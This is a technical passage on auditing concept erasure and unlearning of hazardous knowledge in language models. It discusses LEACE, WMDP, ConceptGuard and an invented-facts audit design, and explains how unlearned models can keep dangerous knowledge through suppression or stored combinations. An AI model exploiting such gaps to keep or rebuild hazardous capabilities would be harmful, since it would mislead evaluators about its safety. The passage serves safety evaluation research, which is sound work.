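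Weighting gaps by group size also gives anyone who wants to pass the test a reason not to collect more data on groups for which the model does poorly. Himmelreich and colleagues discuss a group for which a model is right 15% of the time, compared with 85% overall. The weighted gap is 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 if it makes up 20%. An erasure audit can avoid this incentive by reporting the AUROC and the base rate separately.

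If two combinations leak equally, the more dangerous one matters more, but no statistic can determine which one is more dangerous. The auditor should therefore report both the worst score overall and the worst score among the combinations that someone named as dangerous beforehand.

### Repairing a leak by erasing combinations

If the linear version finds a leak, the natural repair is to apply LEACE again, targeting all the features up to order d. One projection can set all the covariances to zero, as TC-LEACE does for two targets. The edited representation then linearly guards every conjunction of up to d concepts on the data used to fit the projection. No one has reported using LEACE this way.

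The repair deletes at most one direction for each feature. For ten concepts, that is up to 55 directions if the features cover single concepts and pairs, and up to 175 if they also cover triples. Those are 7% and 23% of a representation with 768 dimensions, and 1% and 3% of Llama-2-13B's 5,120. Erasing all 1,023 features, one for every combination of the ten concepts, could delete a fifth of Llama-2-13B's dimensions.

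The actual loss is smaller if some covariances are already zero or are linear combinations of others. If the concepts are independent and the model only adds one vector for each, erasing them one at a time already removes everything.

The number of rounds INLP takes cannot replace this calculation. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) shows that the count can be either one or two even when a single direction is always enough.

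### What the repair costs

The number of deleted dimensions is a poor predictor of how much usefulness a representation loses. In one experiment in *LEACE*, removing gender from BERT's representations of biographies required deleting a single direction. This reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%, and reduced a measure of the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158.

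Removing part of speech at every layer did even more damage to Pythia 6.9B than to LLaMA 7B. Pythia's prediction loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, compared with 2.66 for predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

Removing more directions can even make a representation more useful. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) removes an unwanted property from document representations without using labels for it. In a collection of documents in three languages, removing two directions of high variance instead of one reduced a linear probe's AUROC for the property from 0.906 to 0.634 and raised a score for finding relevant documents from 0.897 to 0.968. Removing many more directions brought smaller reductions in leakage and made the search results worse.

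Erasing a product of two unwanted concepts can remove something the model needs. For example, in statements about cities, the product of truth and negation encodes whether the city is in the named country. An auditor should therefore compare the model's performance after the repair with its performance after deleting the same number of random directions. They should also test the model on the tasks the developer wants to preserve.

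The repair is also less reliable on new data, especially for rare combinations. He and colleagues estimate how much linear signal remains when someone erases a strongly encoded label using a finite sample. For a representation with D dimensions, n texts in the eraser's data and a label with frequency p, the highest AUROC that a linear probe could reach on new texts is roughly

Φ( √( (D − 1) / (2np(1 − p)) ) )

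where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With 768 dimensions and 73,400 texts, this is 0.56 for a label that applies to half the texts and 0.77 for a label that applies to 1%. A real attacker would do worse, since they would have to learn the remaining direction from their own data. A developer who erases rare combinations therefore needs many examples of each.

A nonlinear leak needs a different repair. A developer could use Saillenfest and Lemberger's method to treat the exact cell as a single concept with many values and try to match the distributions of all the cells, instead of adding up one loss per concept. Ten concepts could require matching 1,024 distributions, some with very few examples. The developer also has to choose how many dimensions to keep. Saillenfest and Lemberger propose keeping as many as possible while a leakage score stays below a limit,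 and an auditor could use the worst combination's score as the leakage score.

Akbari and colleagues remove nonlinear information gradually and track how much less useful the representations become. They find that erasure reduces usefulness less in more capable models, whose representations separate different properties better. They measured this for single attributes, so we can't tell from their results how much usefulness would be lost by erasing combinations. Simai and colleagues point out that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. After any repair, the auditor should train new probes on the new representations and confirm the results on texts that weren't used in the repair.

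## Checking the unlearning of dangerous knowledge

The standard test of whether a model has unlearned dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

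Because the questions had to be safe to publish, Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that leads up to dangerous information, borders on it or forms part of it, and dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive.

### How developers score unlearning

Evaluators score each domain separately and report the results alongside those from a general knowledge test, usually MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Ideally, the WMDP score falls to near 25% and the MMLU score doesn't change.

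Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, report such scores for Yi-34B-Chat, an open model with 34 billion parameters, and compare two unlearning methods. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), by Li and colleagues, trains the model to give hazardous texts meaningless representations while keeping those of ordinary texts close to the originals. The new method, UUE, inserts small adjustable layers into the model and changes them only along directions that ordinary texts hardly use.

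| Accuracy of Yi-34B-Chat | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% |
| After RMU | 51.2% | 29.0% | 70.6% |
| After UUE | 45.2% | 27.4% | 71.0% |

These scores include lucky guesses. If a model picks one of the four options at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of s means that it knows (s − 0.25)/0.75 of the answers. By this estimate, UUE reduced the share of known answers from 33% to 3% in cybersecurity, but only from 67% to 27% in biology.

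The MMLU score matters because a model that has lost its general knowledge also fails WMDP. Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent on the smaller model Zephyr-7B, training it to assign low probability to the hazardous texts. Its WMDP scores fell to 24.7% in biology and 24.3% in cybersecurity, but its MMLU score also fell, from 60.8% to 24.3%, so it had lost nearly all its other knowledge too.

Chemistry is missing from the table. Li and colleagues measured chemistry knowledge but did not try to unlearn it, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities. Wang and colleagues did not score it.

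### Domain scores and marginal probes

A domain score resembles a marginal probe because it covers only one subject. The biology score averages over biology questions regardless of what the model knows about cybersecurity, and neither the biology score nor the cybersecurity score includes questions chosen because they require knowledge of both.

The analogy has limits, because answering a question is different from having a decodable concept. A model can fail every question about a subject while its weights still store the answers.

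Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, describe a method that compares each query with the subjects to be forgotten and, if it finds a match, rotates the model's representation away from them. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, but its MMLU score only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Yet it changes no weights, and Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content stays in the parameters.

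*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *removal*, which eliminates the influence of training data on a model's parameters, from *suppression*, which keeps content out of the model's outputs. Either can produce a low WMDP score. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) found that WMDP scores from single questions can overstate how much a model has forgotten.

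Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to pick the correct answer from the unlearned model's representations, to check whether the answers were still hidden there. They used half of the questions for training and half for testing. The probe did only slightly better than guessing. This is some evidence that the knowledge was not merely suppressed, but a nonlinear probe might have done better, and the test included no questions designed to combine domains.

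The algebra of conjunctions doesn't apply to domain scores either. The labels a, b and ab describe the same text, so their covariances with a representation determine its covariance with "A and B". But two domain scores are averages over different questions, and the score on questions that need both subjects can't be calculated from them.

### Three problems with combinations

An invented example helps distinguish three problems. Suppose a model has learned that the Lantern Fair takes place in the town of Ostrel (fact A) and that Ostrel's mayor is Ida Venn (fact B). Answering the question "Who is the mayor of the town that hosts the Lantern Fair?" normally requires both facts.

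A developer might target both facts without removing their combination. Some training texts could have included the fact that Ida Venn is mayor of the fair's host town, without naming the town. After unlearning, the model can't correctly answer where the fair takes place or who governs Ostrel, but it can still answer who the host town's mayor is. This corresponds to the failure derived earlier for representations, where tests for A and B pass but the combination remains. It also produces a kind of conditional leakage, since anyone who knows that the fair takes place in Ostrel can infer from the answer who governs Ostrel.

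A developer may instead keep both facts on purpose, because each is harmless and useful, and remove only the joint answer. A model that can reason will then work out the answer again. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider this a basic limit on unlearning for safety. They argue that a fact can be fairly localised in a model, but a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge working together, so a harmful capability can emerge from pieces that all seem harmless. They want evaluators to check whether the remaining knowledge could combine in this way. Their paper reviews the field and doesn't measure how often this happens.

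In this second case, marginal tests for A and B would correctly show that the model has learned both. The mistake would be to infer from the missing joint statement that the model can't produce the joint answer.

The third problem is how to remove a combination while keeping its parts. The model would have to answer the two questions separately, and answer joint questions about other towns, but not the joint question about the Lantern Fair. This is hard because every fact the developer preserves helps the model reason its way back to the removed answer.

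WMDP relies partly on the assumption that removing components of dangerous knowledge makes the whole less available. To test whether unlearning extends to more dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. The public questions are therefore a reasonable proxy for more sensitive ones in the same domain. But the withheld questions used the same format, so the result provides little evidence about tasks that require a model to connect several facts.

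Li and colleagues also note that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed for a weapon. This becomes less reassuring as models get better at reasoning.

### What experiments on combinations have measured

The closest experiments mostly test removing a combination while keeping its parts. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) treat a harmful use as a concept combined with a harmful purpose. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts about 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and social engineering. Each pair contains a harmful and a benign use of the same concept. They first trained models on both halves of every pair, then tried four methods to make the models unlearn the harmful half.

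Another language model graded the answers to new queries for harmfulness and helpfulness. *Contextual separation* is the average helpfulness on benign queries minus the average harmfulness on harmful ones, so higher is better. The results for Llama-3.1-8B follow.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
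| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Benign half plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent suppressed the harmful answers but also most of the helpful ones. RMU did best of the four methods, with half the separation of a model that had never seen the harmful texts. On the Qwen-2.5 models, RMU's separation rose with size, from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion, but Kale and Harris did not train a 32-billion-parameter model on benign texts alone for comparison.

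The method also mattered less than the concept and the model. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

ConceptGuard scores one concept at a time and has no questions designed to require two. A model could get a perfect score by recognising harmful purposes in general, without treating any particular concept differently. Writing style might help it do this, since GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones. Kale and Harris also left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so their results concern less severe harms than those WMDP covers.

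An image model that can draw a child and can draw beer can also draw a child drinking beer, and a developer may want to prevent only the combination. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*. Their method, TRuST, finds the parameters that most affect how well an image matches the unwanted description, adjusts only those, and repeats the search after every step because the relevant parameters change during training.

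They removed up to four combinations, including "Child drinking Alcohol" and "Boy holding a Gun". The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its description, was 31.3 for the original model. After they removed one combination, it was 19.3 for the targeted description and 30.4 for others. After they removed four, the scores were 21.1 and 30.7. In a separate test on "Boy holding a Gun", the edited model could still draw a boy or a gun.

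The CLIP scores are not fully independent evidence, because TRuST also uses CLIP to choose which parameters to change. TIFA, a second measure of how well images match their descriptions, fell only from 0.813 to 0.788 on other descriptions after four removals. Mansi and colleagues tested resistance to adversarial prompts mainly on nudity, a single concept, so their strong results don't show that the removal of combinations is equally robust.

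In these experiments, nobody can inspect the model to check whether it still contains the combination. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to inspect. Each network had two layers and learned to recognise logical clauses, where a clause is a conjunction such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The basic setting had 16 variables and four clauses of four variables each. Each clause stood for a concept, and the researchers tried to remove one while keeping the other three.

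They tuned three unlearning methods until the network no longer detected the target clause, then compared its weights for that clause with the originals. A cosine distance of 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are unrelated. In the neurons that detect clauses, the distance was 0.000 after gradient ascent and 0.004 after subtracting a *task vector*, which is the change in weights that extra training on the target would cause. Both methods therefore left the pattern that encoded the clause almost intact.

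The third method trained a student network to imitate the original on data without the target, and the distance was 1.013. We would expect this distance if the clause were gone, but a newly trained network might also store a clause in different neurons, so the distance alone doesn't prove that the clause was removed.

Kodama and colleagues target the conjunction directly and leave its variables alone, so they don't test whether a combination survives the removal of its parts. Their result does show that a score of zero on joint questions doesn't prove that a model has lost the joint knowledge. It is not yet known whether language models behave like these tiny networks.

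WMDP, ConceptGuard and the language-model studies that use them do not answer the original question. None of them unlearns two subjects and then tests whether the combination remains, either with questions that require both subjects or with a probe for both.

### An audit with invented facts

An auditor could test this without any dangerous material by teaching a model invented facts. The TOFU benchmark, which Wang and colleagues and Turani and colleagues both used, does this with 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions about each. Because the authors don't exist, an evaluator knows which texts taught the model about them and can train a comparison model that never saw those texts. But each question comes from a single author's biography, so the following design adds questions that need two facts. No one has published a test of this design.

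The auditor invents 800 fairs, each in its own town with its own mayor, and trains a model on texts that state these facts. For half of the fairs, the texts also state the combination directly, without naming the town. There are three questions about each fair:

- Where does the fair take place? (fact A)
- Who is mayor of that town, which the question names? (fact B)
- Who is mayor of the town that hosts the fair, which the question doesn't name? (both)

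Each question has four possible answers, and the wrong ones are other invented towns or mayors. To check that the joint questions need both facts, the auditor trains one comparison model on the A facts alone, one on the B facts alone and one on neither. All three should score about 25% on the joint questions. If one scores higher, the wording probably reveals the answer.

The developer then unlearns the A facts and the B facts, using texts that state them separately, and the auditor asks all the questions again. Suppose the auditor gets these results for the 400 fairs whose combination appeared in the training texts.

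| Questions | Score | Share known |
|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 28% | 4% |
| Fact B | 31% | 8% |
| Both, highest score that the separate facts could explain | 28% | 4% |
| Both, observed | 40% | 20% |

A model that works out the joint answer from its parts must know both parts, so the share of joint answers it knows can't exceed the smaller of the two separate shares. Here that limit is 4%, which corresponds to a score of 28%. If the surviving facts were unrelated, the model would know both parts for only 0.3% of the fairs. The observed score of 40% is 12 points above the 28% limit, and that difference has a standard error of about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

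The excess may arise because the model stored the combination itself, or because it still contains the separate facts even though the separate questions failed to bring them out. The other 400 fairs, whose combination never appeared in the training texts, help distinguish these causes. If their joint score is near 25%, stored combinations are the likely cause. If it is also near 40%, the model has probably kept the separate facts, which is a more ordinary case of incomplete unlearning.

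A low score on questions that combine two facts needs checking too, because the model may be bad at connecting facts. The auditor should therefore include pairs of facts that the developer didn't target. If the model answers the separate questions about these pairs but fails the joint ones, its failure on the targeted pairs is weak evidence of unlearning.

The same questions can test whether a developer can remove a combination while keeping its parts. Here the developer targets only the joint answers for some fairs. The removal succeeds if accuracy on those answers falls to 25% while the separate answers, and the joint answers about other fairs, stay correct. If the targeted joint answers also stay correct, the model may have rebuilt them from the facts it was meant to keep, which is the danger that Barez and colleagues describe.

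### Probing for joint knowledge

A model can stop giving answers but keep the knowledge, so the auditor should also probe its representations. If a probe can detect whether invented claims are true on new examples, that is evidence that the model has stored something, because the truth of an invented claim can't be read from its words. A probe for whether a text mentions a fair and a mayor would be useless here, since the words alone reveal that.

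Each text for the probe makes two claims, one about which town holds a fair and one about who is mayor of that town. Let a = +1 if the claim about the fair is true and b = +1 if the claim about the mayor is true. Suppose another town, Marl, has a mayor named Tom Askew.

| Claims in the text | a | b | ab | Is the named mayor the host town's mayor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Lantern Fair is in Ostrel, whose mayor is Ida Venn | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
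| The Lantern Fair is in Ostrel, whose mayor is Tom Askew | +1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| The Lantern Fair is in Marl, whose mayor is Tom Askew | −1 | +1 | −1 | No |
| The Lantern Fair is in Marl, whose mayor is Ida Venn | −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes |

The last column matches ab exactly. A model that has lost both separate facts, but remembers that the host town's mayor is Ida Venn, can tell the first and last texts from the middle two but can't tell whether either claim is true by itself. If its representations contain this match and nothing else about the claims, probes for a and b fail while a probe for ab succeeds. The earlier parity example was only a constructed vector of numbers, but this case shows that a language model might naturally have knowledge with the same structure.

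The auditor trains new probes for a, b, ab and "both claims are true" on the unlearned model, and tests them on fairs left out of the probes' training data. The false claims in each part of the data should use only towns and mayors from that part, since a probe might otherwise learn the invented facts from its own training texts. As a check, the auditor repeats everything on the comparison model that was never trained on the facts, where all four probes should do no better than chance.

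The questions and the probes complement each other because a probe may find knowledge that the model doesn't use in its answers. But neither shows that a model has lost real dangerous knowledge, since it may store a few hundred facts from recent training differently from knowledge it met thousands of times in its original training data. The audit tests the unlearning method, so a pass would be only indirect evidence about unlearning in biology or cybersecurity.

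### Cost, legitimate use and what users already know

One objection is that combined tests cost too much. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on their questions, roughly $50 each, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every one. Three domains form only three pairs, but 1,000 facts form 499,500. At the same price per question, testing a random sample of 400 pairs would cost about $20,000 and give a good estimate of the average leak, but it could easily miss a rare leak. If one pair in 1,000 leaks, the sample has a two-in-three chance of containing no leaking pair.

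Experts could make tests more likely to catch dangerous combinations by naming the pairs that worry them most. But a real question that joins two dangerous pieces of knowledge may reveal that they belong together, so the most important questions probably should not be published. Invented facts avoid this problem and are easy to produce, since a program can generate them from templates. A sensible approach would be to compare unlearning methods openly on invented facts and keep a small set of expert questions private.

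Another objection is that combined tests will push developers to remove more knowledge, including knowledge that legitimate users need. Unlearning single domains already removes some of it. Li and colleagues found that unlearning biosecurity and cybersecurity left Zephyr-7B's knowledge of college biology and computer science mostly intact but caused large losses in introductory virology and computer security. Barez and colleagues add that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may be worse at noticing and avoiding them.

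This is a strong argument against removing every component of every dangerous combination, but a weaker one against testing, because a developer can respond to a leak in other ways. Li and colleagues suggest releasing an unlearned model to the public and reserving the original for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. A developer could also try to remove only the combination, although ConceptGuard suggests that current methods do this poorly in language models.

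The hardest objection is that users can supply the missing facts themselves. If a prompt states where the Lantern Fair takes place, the model needs only fact B to name the host town's mayor. If the prompt states both facts, even a model that has never heard of the fair can answer, and unlearning can't prevent this without damaging the model's ability to reason. Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that, in general, removing data from a model doesn't guarantee what it will output, because models generalise beyond their training data, and that suppressing some outputs can't control what people do with the rest.

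An auditor can still measure how much the model contributes beyond what the user already knows. The auditor can ask the joint questions with neither fact in the prompt, with only A, with only B, and with both, and give the same prompts to the comparison model that never saw the facts. Suppose that with fact A in the prompt, the unlearned model scores 55% and the comparison model 25%. The unlearned model then still supplies fact B for about 40% of the fairs, which would help a user who already knows A. With both facts in the prompt, the two models should score about the same, and any remaining danger comes from the user's knowledge and the model's general ability to reason.
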